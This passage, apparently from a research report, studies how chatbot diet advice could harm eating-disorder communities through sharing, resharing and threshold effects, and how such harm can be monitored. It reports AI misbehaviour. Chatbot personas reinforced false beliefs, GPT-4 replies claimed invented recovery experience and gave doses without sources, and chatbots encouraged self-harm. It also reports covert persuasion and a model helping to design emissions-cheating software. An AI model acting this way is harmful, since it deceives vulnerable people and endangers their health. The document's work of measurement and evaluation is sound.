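It is less clear how much of the wave was due to copying. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise around the start of April, shortly after OpenAI updated GPT-4o. If many people met the same altered model at once, similar characters could have appeared without being passed on. The update would then be a shared environment, in the terms used for Leah's group. Some users were upset to find "their" insights in strangers' posts, which Lopez takes as a sign that the themes often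 arose independently. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know whether each user had seen a seed before the character first appeared.

The sample is too weak to show how common any of this was. Lopez collected cases by hand, looked mainly at people who posted publicly on Reddit, and recognised cases partly by their shared themes and symbols, so the search was bound to find similar cases. In a discussion of the post, Lopez reported recording 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The post also lists drug use and mental illness among the strongest predictors, but it has no comparison group of chatbot users without such a persona.

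Readers disagreed about why people copied the text. Lopez compares most of the personas to parasites because they reinforced false beliefs in users, who then helped them spread. One reader replied that people who believe a chatbot is suffering may post on its behalf out of kindness, and that nobody can predict what will spread without knowing what people believe about it. Another preferred to study the mechanics of copying without examining those beliefs. For an evaluator, the first reader has the better argument, because people choose what to pass on. Members of a pro-eating-disorder community might share a persona because it is strict, or because using it shows commitment.

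Posts from eating-disorder personas will probably be harder to find than spiral posts, which were long, full of odd symbols, and off topic in most forums. A chatbot's meal plan would look like any other post in a group that already trades meal plans.

### Chatbots and generated accounts in the group

An AI reply can also appear in a group discussion as if another member had written it. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) studied how well such replies would fit the norms of five Reddit communities for recovery from opioid use. They compiled the norms from the communities' written rules, comments that members had upvoted or downvoted, and 61 research articles. They then had GPT-4 answer questions from a set of 17,341 posts, all written before ChatGPT existed. A second language model judged whether each answer followed each norm, and the team checked a small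 sample of its judgements against human ones.

These communities value first-hand experience, and 30% of GPT-4's replies included claims of it, in one case of having come off the same medication as the person asking. About 35% of the replies presented the writer as a trustworthy expert, and 80% used the community's own slang. Most replies also followed protective norms, such as respecting anonymity (94%) and not overloading people with information (85%). But about 35% gave prescriptive guidance, sometimes with specific doses, and only 5% cited a source.

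A reply can therefore be more dangerous because it fits in. A moderator who checks whether a comment is friendly, on topic and written in familiar language might approve advice based on an invented recovery. The expert reviewers also found that GPT-4 sometimes endorsed a person's wish to stop treatment without mentioning the risks. The study did not test the equivalent in an eating-disorder group, where a supposed fellow sufferer would endorse someone's wish to restrict their eating.

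GPT-4 is also an old model, and the percentages may depend on the instructions the team gave it. The team generated the replies for analysis and did not post them, so nobody knows whether members would have believed them, challenged them or passed them on.

The closest eating-disorder study, *Collective Voice* (2025), tested a chatbot that tells the stories of people who have recovered. When users asked about its past, it replied as someone who had been through an eating disorder. Some users then saw their own struggles as part of a process others had also been through, which is a possible benefit of a peer-like chatbot. But each participant talked to it alone, so there were no other group members it could affect.

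Accounts that post AI-generated people are easier to find. Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (September 2026) described a review of dozens of posts with AI-generated fitness influencers or body transformations. Some were labeled as AI, but many were not. According to Polskie Radio's *Fake AI ‘weight-loss transformations’ flood social media, targeting young women, researchers say* (2026), in August the broadcaster Deutsche Welle found more than 11 TikTok accounts that spread fake before-and-after clips connected with a fitness app.

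The psychologist Katy Bruchmann told Axios that such accounts could start a cycle in which virtual influencers copy very thin celebrities and real people then measure themselves against a more extreme standard. To test this, researchers would have to compare groups that saw many such accounts with groups that saw few. The reports establish only that the accounts exist, not whether they take part in pro-eating-disorder communities or how members treat them there.

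### The same answer for many people

A group can also change when its members don't share a model's outputs with each other. If thousands of people privately ask a chatbot how to lose weight and get much the same plan, they may start eating in similar ways. Someone who never uses a chatbot might then notice that all her friends are on the same diet.

An early experiment showed this kind of convergence in writing. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories were more similar to one another. Someone judging a single story would have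 missed the similarity, just as a single-conversation test would approve each copy of a sensible-looking plan.

Switching to a different chatbot may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real users and used a sample of them to compare more than 70 models. Each model tended to repeat itself, and models from different companies often gave very similar answers. When the team asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. A member of Leah's group who asks a second chatbot to check the first might therefore mistake a shared tendency for independent confirmation.

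Similarity also changes the risk to a group. The 40% chance that at least one of the 50 members of Leah's group gets a dangerous reply depended on the replies varying independently. When replies tend to resemble one another, it is more likely that no member will get a dangerous reply, but if one does, several others probably will too.

Neither study was about dieting. Jiang and colleagues compared what models wrote, not what people did afterwards. Advice may also converge less than metaphors do, because models adjust it to the user. For example, Wang and colleagues found that replies to the same question changed with the body size users disclosed. No one has tested whether similar chatbot answers make people eat more alike.

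### Tracing an output through a group

To combine these pieces of evidence, an evaluator can start with a random sample of posts, including comments and images, from a defined group over a fixed period. If 30 posts in a sample of 1,000 come from a model, the estimated share is 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 4%. Thirty posts are too few to study reactions in detail, so the evaluator can also search for words such as "ChatGPT" to find more examples. Posts from that search must not count toward the estimated share, because the evaluator chose them for mentioning AI.

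Other sampling methods suit other questions. Graphika collected the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight Reddit forums about chatbots. This is a sensible way to find popular themes, but it cannot show what share of all posts had a given feature. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two forums about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction. People join such forums because they are worried, so the posts can show what troubles them but not how common those troubles are among chatbot users.

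The next step is to record how strong the evidence is that each item came from an AI, because a yes-or-no label would give a link to the original conversation the same weight as a guess based on style.

| Evidence of AI origin | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Working link to the chatbot conversation | Strong | It may omit hidden instructions, and few people post one |
| Screenshot of the conversation | Fairly strong | The poster can crop or fake it |
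| Poster's own statement | Moderate | The poster may be wrong or joking, or may have edited the text |
| Close match to an output of known origin | Moderate | A person may have written the original that both copied |
| Style, visual faults or a detector's verdict | Weak | Human work can look generated, and generated work can look human |

Two people should grade the posts independently and report how often they disagreed. The evaluator can then look for later copies and record the date and account of each. Copied images and passages are fairly easy to match. A new output from a shared prompt is harder to match, and a member may also repeat the advice in her own words. These three cases need separate codes because only the member who runs the prompt is directly exposed to the model.

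Two similar plans may have been generated separately. Before concluding that one was copied, the evaluator should run the same prompt perhaps 20 times, on more than one model, to see how similar the outputs are without copying. A repeated spelling mistake or a reply that thanks the original poster is much better evidence of copying than the same ordinary advice in the same order.

The last step is to code how the group responds to the output. Members may say they will follow it, ask for the prompt, compare it with their own plans, warn against it or ignore it. People who know eating disorders should do at least part of this coding. Winecoff and Klyman report that automated tools for detecting thinspiration often misjudge its sentiment compared with experts. The evaluator should also code similar human-written posts from the same weeks. If members praise every strict plan, their praise for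 Leah's screenshot reflects the group more than the chatbot.

Part of Zhu and colleagues' method could be used to code posts at scale. They used language models to give each post one main theme and to extract short phrases as evidence, then published neutral summaries of example posts to protect people's privacy. One theme per post would be too few here, since a reply can praise a plan and also warn against it. Researchers should also report how many posts were dropped at each step. Zhu and colleagues' percentages by theme imply a total of about 1,185 posts, fewer than half of the 2,428 they collected.

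Reddit accounts are pseudonymous, so the team had no information on users' ages or other characteristics. An evaluator of eating-disorder groups would have the same problem and should assume that some members are children. The evaluator's study should therefore have an ethics review and a plan for members who seem to be in immediate danger. Researchers should not publish working prompts or personas, or post test outputs in the group to see what happens.

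### Why the counts stay uncertain

Counts based on disclosure miss everyone who doesn't mention the chatbot, and they can also give the wrong trend. Suppose members of a group share 60 AI-generated posts one year and label half of them, then share 100 the next year but label only a fifth. The count falls from 30 to 20 while the real number rises by two-thirds. This could happen if chatbots became too ordinary to mention, or if moderators banned generated posts and members stopped admitting to them. One of the opioid communities that Mittal and colleagues studied has a rule encouraging members to disclose AI use, which could make a researcher's count more complete if members follow it.

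Software that claims to detect AI text doesn't solve the problem. Forum posts are often short, and members may edit a chatbot's answer or mix it with their own words. Some people also write in a style that resembles a chatbot's. If a detector flags a share f of posts, catches a share s of the AI-generated ones and wrongly flags a share e of the human ones, the true share p is:

p = (f − e) / (s − e)

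Suppose the detector flags 8% of posts and catches 70% of AI-generated ones. If it wrongly flags 2% of human posts, the true share of AI posts is about 9%. If it wrongly flags 5%, the true share is under 5%, and if it wrongly flags 8%, there may be no AI posts at all. A difference of a few percentage points in the false positive rate can therefore change whether the group appears to use AI.

An evaluator can estimate the detector's false alarm rate by running it on the group's posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since almost every flag on those posts will be a mistake. The rate may have changed since then, because the group's membership changes and people may now write more like chatbots. Visual clues can also become outdated. Polskie Radio mentions unnatural hand movements in the weight-loss clips, but better video models will make fewer such errors.

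Unlabelled copying is even harder to correct for. A member may read Leah's plan, adopt it and describe it a month later as her own routine. Neither disclosure nor a detector would connect her post to the chatbot, yet the advice may be most persuasive then, because it seems to come from a friend's experience. An evaluator could privately ask a sample of members where their plans came from, but some will not remember and others will never have known. It is most honest to report a range, from the number of posts proven to come from AI to an estimate that also includes suspected ones.

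## Estimating harm to a population from a failure rate

The harm that AI-generated posts do to a group depends on the model's failure rate, but also on how many people use the model, how often they share its replies, how many others read those replies and how strongly the readers react. An evaluator therefore could not work out the harm from an exact failure rate alone, or from an exact count of the posts. A rough calculation shows how much the other quantities matter.

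### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people have 1,000,000 conversations a week with a chatbot about losing weight, and it gives a dangerous reply in 1 of every 1,000. That makes 1,000 direct exposures a week, at a failure rate well below those that published tests have found on difficult prompts. Now suppose users post 5% of the dangerous replies and each post has 400 viewers:

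1,000 × 0.05 × 400 = 20,000 indirect exposures

For each person who received a dangerous reply, 20 others saw one second-hand. If users posted only 0.1% of the dangerous replies, indirect exposures would fall from 20,000 to 400 with the same failure rate.

The 5% is the share of dangerous replies that users post, which may differ from the share of all replies that they post. The 20,000 is a count of views, so a person who reads all 50 posts adds 50 to it.

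### Reposts

Some viewers will pass the reply on. Let R be the average number of further posts that each post causes. One original post then leads to R reposts, those lead to R² more, and so on. The total number of posts for each original, M, is:

M = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Everything after the 1 is R times the whole series, so M = 1 + RM, which gives:

M = 1 / (1 − R)

This resharing multiplier exists only when R is below 1. At 1 or above, the series grows without limit, and real spread would stop only when the posts ran out of new readers. If every repost also has 400 viewers, the example gives:

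| R | Multiplier | Posts | Indirect exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 | 40,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 500 | 200,000 |

The multiplier changes fastest when R is close to 1. Raising R from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the multiplier from 10 to 20, which would cancel the benefit of halving the failure rate. The total also takes longer to accumulate when R is high. The original posts and the first two rounds of reposts make up 88% of the eventual total when R is 0.5 but only 27% when R is 0.9, where an early count would miss most of the spread.

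Both values are realistic for some material. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed who had reposted from whom and divided the number of posts in each round by the number in the round before. This ratio averaged 0.46 for tweets about Ireland's 2015 same-sex marriage referendum and 0.90 for a set of 2010 tweets with web links. It stayed roughly constant over many rounds, as the formula requires.

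However, the data excluded tweets that nobody reposted, and the set with web links favoured popular tweets. Reposts caused by original posts therefore need to be measured separately. If each original causes R₁ reposts on average and each repost causes R more, the multiplier is 1 + R₁/(1 − R). With R₁ at 0.1 and R at 0.9, the multiplier is 2. An evaluator who measured only posts that had already begun to spread would use 0.9 for both and get 10, overestimating the total fivefold.

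A post can also matter without spreading. *Cascades* (2017) found that most tweets are never reshared, yet these tweets make up a significant share of what an average user reads.

Averages also hide the role of luck. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a tool for simulating recommendation systems, cites earlier work in which about one post in 1,000 became popular, commonly because accounts with large followings reshared it. At 50 posts a week, one would become popular about every 20 weeks, so someone who watched for a single week would probably miss it.

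R also depends on the audience. *An "Opinion Reproduction Number" for Infodemics in a Bounded-Confidence Content-Spreading Process* (2024) simulated content spreading through networks of people who were more or less receptive to it. Sharing stayed very low until receptiveness passed a certain level, then grew. An R measured among the general public could therefore be much too low for a pro-eating-disorder community.

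### When indirect harm is larger than direct harm

Let k be the effect of one indirect exposure as a fraction of the effect of one direct exposure. With k = 0.1, ten people who see a screenshot are harmed as much in total as one person who receives the reply. Dividing the indirect harm by the direct harm gives:

Indirect harm / direct harm = share posted × viewers × multiplier × k

Indirect harm exceeds direct harm when this product is greater than 1. In the example with k = 0.1, the product is 0.05 × 400 × 1 × 0.1 = 2 without reposts, 4 when R = 0.5, and 20 when R = 0.9. Even without reposts, direct harm would be larger only if k were below 0.05.

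The failure rate does not appear in this ratio, so reducing it tenfold would reduce both kinds of harm tenfold and leave the ratio unchanged. A low failure rate therefore limits the total harm only if something also limits the number of conversations, the harm from each failure and this product.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that people must both receive a message and accept it, which gives one way to think about k. Suppose one viewer in five reads the posted plan properly, and a reader is half as likely to accept it as the person who asked for it. Then k is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

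Nobody has measured k for diet advice, and the nearest evidence is about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than a fixed message written by AI, and one with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. The fixed message had 66% to 71% of the effect of a conversation, which would put k at about 0.7. That is probably too high for a post in a busy thread, because people in an experiment pay attention to what the researchers show them. But k could be higher for a friend's post, which comes with an endorsement. In Fiji, friends' access to television predicted girls' symptoms when the girls' own viewing did not, so k might exceed 1.

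Researchers could measure k by adapting an existing experiment. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, randomly assigned people to a three-round conversation with a model, a single message tailored to them by the model, or a conversation about something unrelated. Researchers would add a fourth group, who would read a message that the model had written for somebody else but that appeared to come from a peer. The advice would have to be harmless or helpful, since giving volunteers a dangerous diet plan would be unethical.

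| Input | Invented value | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations a week | 1,000,000 | Developers could count them |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | Measured on test prompts, seldom on ordinary use |
| Share of dangerous replies posted | 5% | Nobody has measured it |
| Viewers per post | 400 | Platforms could count them, once someone identifies the posts |
| R | 0.5 or 0.9 | Measured for some tweets, but not for chatbot advice |
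| k | 0.1 | Nobody has measured it for diet advice |

The gaps leave a very wide range of estimates for indirect harm. If users post 0.5% of dangerous replies, each post has 50 viewers, the multiplier is 1.1 and k is 0.01, indirect harm is about 0.3% of direct harm. If users post 5%, each post has 400 viewers, the multiplier is 10 and k is 0.5, indirect harm is 100 times direct harm. The formula cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth, but it shows that measuring the failure rate more precisely would not help.

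### Small risks spread over many people

So far, the calculation has counted only replies that would fail a test. Replies that pass can also cause harm if each carries a small risk and there are enough of them. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, illustrates this principle with Down's syndrome. In his figures, the condition affected 13.1 of every 1,000 births to mothers aged 40 to 44, but only 0.7 per 1,000 to mothers under 30. Yet mothers under 30 had so many more children that they accounted for 51% of cases, while mothers aged 40 or over accounted for 13%.

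The same can happen with advice. Suppose each of the 1,000 dangerous replies has a 1 in 100 chance of making someone ill, and each of the 999,000 others has a 1 in 20,000 chance. The dangerous replies cause 10 cases and the others cause about 50. A grader reading a reply could hardly detect a risk of 1 in 20,000, particularly in the general diet advice that clinicians worry about because it looks ordinary.

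Rose also observed that populations often differ because everyone in one is shifted a little, not because it contains a few unusual people. Suppose that scores for disordered eating follow a normal curve and that doctors regard anyone more than two standard deviations above the average as ill. About 2.3% of people are then ill. If every score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, a change few people would notice in themselves, the share rises to 2.9%, which means roughly 6,000 more ill people in a population of a million.

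A cause that reaches everyone is also the hardest to find. In Rose's example, everybody in a country smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Comparing people with and without lung cancer there would suggest that the disease was genetic, because only susceptibility would differ between them. Comparing members of Leah's group with each other could miss the effect of the thread in the same way, because they all read it.

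Rose's argument leads to what he called the prevention paradox, that a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person in it. A slightly more careful answer to every diet question might prevent many cases, although hardly any user would be better off. Small harms also add up across a population. Rose described a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved in a trial, even though its fatal complication rate was only about 1 in 1,000 a year. A chatbot that refused every question about food might similarly do more harm than good, because many users need the answer for ordinary reasons.

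The weak point in applying Rose's argument to chatbots is the risk assigned to ordinary replies. Rose had birth records showing that the risk to younger mothers was small but real. Nobody has shown that an acceptable diet reply carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, and such replies may be harmless or beneficial on average.

### Thresholds in a group

Adding up small risks treats each person separately, but people in a group also respond to what others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person does it too. He imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds for joining a riot of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person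 with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter.

A smaller version shows what a chatbot could do. Ten members of Leah's group are deciding whether to diet strictly:

| Time | Members' thresholds | Average | Members who end up dieting strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot's reply | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| After the chatbot's reply | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |

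At first, only the member with threshold 0 diets, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. Then one of the members with a threshold of 2 asks a chatbot whether strict dieting is reasonable. It gives a balanced answer that would pass any test, and her threshold falls to 1. She starts dieting, which makes two dieters, so the next member joins, and so on until all ten are dieting. Nine people have changed their behaviour, although only one spoke to the chatbot.

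An account that posts AI-generated progress pictures could have the same effect without changing anyone's threshold. If members of the original group mistake it for a real dieter, they will think two people are dieting, and both members with a threshold of 2 will join. That makes four apparent dieters, so the rest of the group joins too.

These thresholds were chosen to make the group unstable. In a group with thresholds of 0, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the same reply would change nothing. The model also treats dieting as a yes-or-no choice and assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing. Members of pro-eating-disorder communities see what others claim to do, which may not be true. Granovetter deliberately did not specify where thresholds come from, and no study described so far has measured them in such a community.

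The model is still a reason to be cautious about averages. Granovetter warned against inferring people's dispositions from what a group ends up doing, since two nearly identical groups can end up behaving very differently. If two groups start using a chatbot and only one turns to strict dieting, the chatbot may still have had much the same effect on individuals in both.

### Simulating the effects of advice before release

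Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they can observe its effects on real groups, so some researchers have tried to predict the consequences of its advice. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to predict what might happen if people acted on a reply. The model lists events that the advice could cause, then events that those could cause, and so on. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and whether it would occur within days, months or years. The process stops at a set depth or when only unlikely events remain.

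The system then selects the most likely and serious events, identifies the groups of people they would affect and describes each group's probable concerns. The original model uses these descriptions to rewrite its reply. Developers can also train a model on the rewritten replies so that it doesn't need the simulation later.

The team wrote a test of 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to indirect harm. A language model drafted the prompts and a person checked them. The team's method was more than 20% better than the alternatives at recognising such prompts. On three existing safety benchmarks, GPT-4o compared the rewritten replies of an older open-weight model with replies produced by other methods. It chose the rewritten replies 52% to 95% of the time, depending on the benchmark and the competing method.

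These results show that thinking about consequences can lead a model to write replies that another model considers safer, but not that the predicted consequences would happen. The team came closest to testing the predictions with one historical case, Volkswagen's use of software to cheat in emissions tests. They removed the date and names and asked the model for help designing such software. Its first reply helped, but after the simulation predicted investigations and public outrage, the model advised against it. The description is so distinctive that the model may have recognised the scandal anyway, and a single case with a known bad outcome can't show how often the method raises false alarms.

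Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the uncertainty of each step. Of the errors they classified in the predicted chains of events, 71.6% were causal inconsistencies. These errors matter because cause and effect is the part of a prediction that an evaluator needs most.

For a diet reply, this kind of simulation could still help testers identify people they had not considered, such as a user's younger sister or teammates, but it cannot supply R or k. A numerical simulation could combine the resharing formula with thresholds and show how the outcome varies with the assumptions, but it would also need real measurements.

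Researchers could check such a simulation the way Gleeson and colleagues checked their equations. They fitted the equations to the number of reposts that each post received, then tested whether the equations reproduced the size and duration of whole chains, which they did fairly well. For chatbot advice, researchers could give a simulator the first month of a group's posts and have it predict the second. The test should use events from after the underlying model's training data ends, so that the outcomes aren't already in that data, and should include advice that turned out to be harmless. If events that the simulator rates highly likely happen no more often than those it rates unlikely, its predictions are useless. The simulator should also do better than a simple guess that the second month will resemble the first.

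### Objections to the estimate

Most people who see a post will ignore it, so the number of people exposed overstates the number harmed. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI is far more persuasive in studies than in ordinary life because volunteers have agreed to pay attention. When one US election campaign sent voters messages from a chatbot, only 1.7% responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is roughly two or three of every 1,000 people contacted. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience.

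In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive in conversation than professional canvassers and champion debaters. They traced its advantage to how quickly it could supply large amounts of information. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer can't respond to a reader's doubts, so it loses some of what makes the chatbot persuasive.

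Both points are reasons to use a small k, not to leave out indirect exposure. With 20 indirect exposures for each direct one, a k of 0.02 would still add 40% to the direct harm. Members of a pro-eating-disorder community also probably pay much more attention than voters who receive an unexpected text message, because they have chosen to read about dieting.

Platforms affect how far a post spreads because they determine how many people see it and how easily they can repost it, so a developer might argue that the platform is to blame. *The COVID-19 Social Media Infodemic* (2020) estimated a separate reproduction number for each platform it studied. All were above 1, but they measured how quickly new people began posting about a subject, so they cannot replace R here.

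In the invented example with R at 0.9 and k at 0.1, the direct harm is equivalent to 1,000 direct exposures and the indirect harm to 20,000. If the developer halves the failure rate, the total falls from 21,000 to 10,500. If the platform instead reduces R to 0.5, the total falls to 5,000. The platform can reduce harm more in this case, but it cannot help the 1,000 people who received the reply directly. The developer could do more if there were few reposts and k were small.

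A better version of the developer's argument is that if Leah had not posted a chatbot's plan, someone might have posted an equally strict one of their own. An estimate of the harm a model adds should leave out posts that replaced equally harmful human ones. If half of the posts did, the model's contribution to indirect harm would be half as large.

Users share good advice too. If they posted 5% of the safe replies in the example, there would be 49,950 safe posts for every 50 dangerous ones. Benefit and harm would then balance if the average safe post did about a thousandth as much good as a dangerous post did harm. Some evidence suggests that good information has an advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a conspiracy theory. The models could shift beliefs in either direction, but arguing against the theory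 greatly improved the social media posts that participants then drafted, while arguing for it had little effect on them. *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter* (2020) cites research that found reliable and unreliable information spreading about equally.

Neither result comes from a group that rewards extreme advice, where members may repost the strict plan and ignore the 999 sensible ones. But a reply can also limit the spread of dieting. In the group of ten who all ended up dieting, a reply that persuaded the member with threshold 1 to wait for a second dieter would have stopped the spread at one person. An evaluator should therefore estimate how often users share each kind of reply.

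The formula also counts every view equally, although the twentieth may add little to the effect of the first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions. In the first, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's position on an economic policy whenever the subject came up over eight weeks. In the other two, people used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

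This is good evidence against simply multiplying exposures. Suppose the 200,000 views in the example came from 10,000 people who each saw 20 posts, and only each person's first view had any effect. With k at 0.1, indirect harm would equal direct harm instead of being 20 times as large.

The experiment is less informative about peers. Participants heard from one chatbot that argued against what they already believed, whereas members of Leah's group hear from many people who encourage what they already want to do. In a threshold model, the number of different people matters, so 20 posts from 20 members could have an effect that 20 messages from one chatbot would not. People who ask for a diet plan have also raised the subject themselves, so in that respect their conversation is more like the open condition than the covert one.

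Even the small effect could matter if it applied to health. If the average score for disordered eating in a population of a million rose by 0.034 standard deviations, the share of people above the two-standard-deviation cut-off would rise from 2.28% to 2.46%, or about 1,900 more people. We don't know whether any chatbot has an effect of that size on eating, and a trial of 3,160 people would be far too small to detect the extra cases.

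## Monitoring for group harm after release

Once people are using a model, evaluators can count conversations, posts and readers instead of assuming numbers for them. But a count of harms can rise because the model has become more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because people are reporting more of what happens. A monitoring plan has to separate these explanations well enough to show when somebody should investigate.

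### Deciding what to count

A vague question, such as how much harm chatbots do to people with eating disorders, can't be answered by counting. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for questions that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For the evening readers in Leah's group, the question might be "Among forum members who see chatbot diet advice only through other people, how many begin dieting strictly each quarter?"

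An evaluator who wanted to monitor groups like Leah's would then make six decisions before collecting any data. The details here are invented:

1. **Outcome:** the share of members whose answers to a private questionnaire pass a fixed cut-off for disordered eating. A second outcome is the share who regard strict dieting as normal, since a norm may shift before symptoms do.
2. **Population:** everyone aged 16 or over who reads or posts in 40 chosen forums, including people who never post.
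3. **Denominator:** the number of members who answered, divided into those who asked a chatbot about dieting, those who met its advice only through others, and those who did neither.
4. **Baseline:** four quarterly surveys before a change such as a new model, so that the evaluator can compare each January with the previous January, when dieting is also common.
5. **Data source:** the survey, with usage figures and a sample of posts as checks.
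6. **Trigger:** the size of rise that will start an investigation, fixed in advance.

The trigger depends on how much the results vary by chance. Suppose 20% of members pass the cut-off and each survey reaches a new random sample of 1,000. The standard error of the difference between two surveys is:

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

A rise of less than about 3.5 points could easily be due to chance. With only 50 answers per survey, even a 15-point rise could be due to chance, so the evaluator has to pool many groups.

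Repeated checking also produces false alarms. Someone who tracks five outcomes for four quarters makes 20 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Requiring a rise of three standard errors, about 5.4 points, would prevent most false alarms but would also delay the response to a real problem. Identifying the cause of a rise that crosses the trigger would still take a study designed for that purpose.

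### A lesson from social media

A problem can look rare or common depending on which outcome is measured. Meta, for example, publishes the "prevalence" of posts that break its rules, meaning their share of all content views. Suppose prevalence is 0.05% and each teenager sees 2,000 posts a week. If the harmful posts are spread evenly, a teenager has a 63% chance (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one that week. Most teenagers would then see something harmful every week, even though only one view in 2,000 is harmful.

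Meta also asked Instagram users about their bad experiences. According to a 2023 lawsuit by a group of US states, more than a quarter of users in a 2021 survey had witnessed bullying in the previous week. Meta's public report for that year put bullying and harassment at roughly 0.05% of Instagram views. Both figures could be accurate, because the 0.05% is a share of views, while the survey figure is a share of users, who judged for themselves what counted as bullying. But the survey would be more useful to a parent who wanted to know what a child was likely to encounter.

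Harmful posts also reach some users more than others. In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta study of 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year. Researchers asked how often the teenagers felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined a sample of what each had seen. Posts about body judgement, disordered eating and similar subjects made up 10.5% of what the 223 most dissatisfied teenagers saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. Instagram's rules did not ban this material, so a count of rule violations would have missed it.

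Meta's researchers said the study did not prove that Instagram made anyone feel worse. Teenagers who already disliked their bodies may have sought out such posts, or lingered on them and so received more. Even so, the study linked what people saw to how they felt, which neither a violation rate nor a chatbot's failure rate can do. Anyone monitoring Leah's group would want to ask members what advice they had seen that week and how it had affected them, including advice that would pass any rubric.

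### When reports double and use triples

Suppose people have 10 million conversations about dieting with a chatbot in one year and submit 40 reports of harm. The next year they have 30 million conversations and submit 80 reports. The rate falls from 4 reports per million conversations to about 2.7, a drop of one-third. A newspaper that wrote that reports had doubled and a company that said each conversation had become less likely to produce one would both be accurate.

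The company could not yet say that its chatbot was safer, because a report requires somebody to notice the harm and submit it:

Reports = conversations × harm per conversation × share of harms reported

The same doubling of reports is therefore consistent with very different changes in the chatbot:

| What else happened in the second year | Change in harm per conversation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Down 33% |
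| Publicity raised the share of harms reported by half | Down 56% |
| People became more secretive, and the share reported halved | Up 33% |
| The share reported was steady, but 40% of the year's reports had not yet arrived | Up 11% |

Whichever row is right, the total number of harms may have grown. If nothing else changed, the total doubled, and clinics would need to treat twice as many people. Estimating how much help people need requires the total, because the rate shows only whether the product is improving.

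Conversations are also the wrong denominator for the evening readers, because they don't have any with the chatbot. If members posted more of the chatbot's replies in the second year, the number of readers could have grown tenfold while conversations only tripled. An evaluator needs a separate estimate of how many people saw the posts.

Mengesha and colleagues tried this separation on real data about suicide and self-harm. They estimated the number of conversations in which US users sought support and a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. That number rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, a factor of about 1.7. The total number of conversations in which users sought such support rose from 4 million to 12 million, a factor of 3. Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 0.55 times its earlier level. The team classes this combination as "mitigating" and,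 after allowing for uncertainty, gives that classification a probability of 59%.

The result depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures. The team assumed that 0.15% of weekly users had such conversations throughout both years and on every company's chatbot, so the trend in exposure reflects only the growth in users. They then multiplied by the share of unsatisfactory replies that OpenAI had measured on deliberately difficult test conversations, which do not represent ordinary use. The fall in harm per conversation therefore restates the improvement in OpenAI's test scores. The example shows how to set out the calculation, but it isn't independent evidence that chatbots became safer.

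In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare an adjusted count of incidents with better records. They adjust the count in three ways that epidemiologists would recognise. They estimate how many recent incidents have not yet reached the database, divide by a measure of use, and correct for public attention, for example with Google search trends. They then place each kind of harm in one of six phases, from no recorded incidents, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control.

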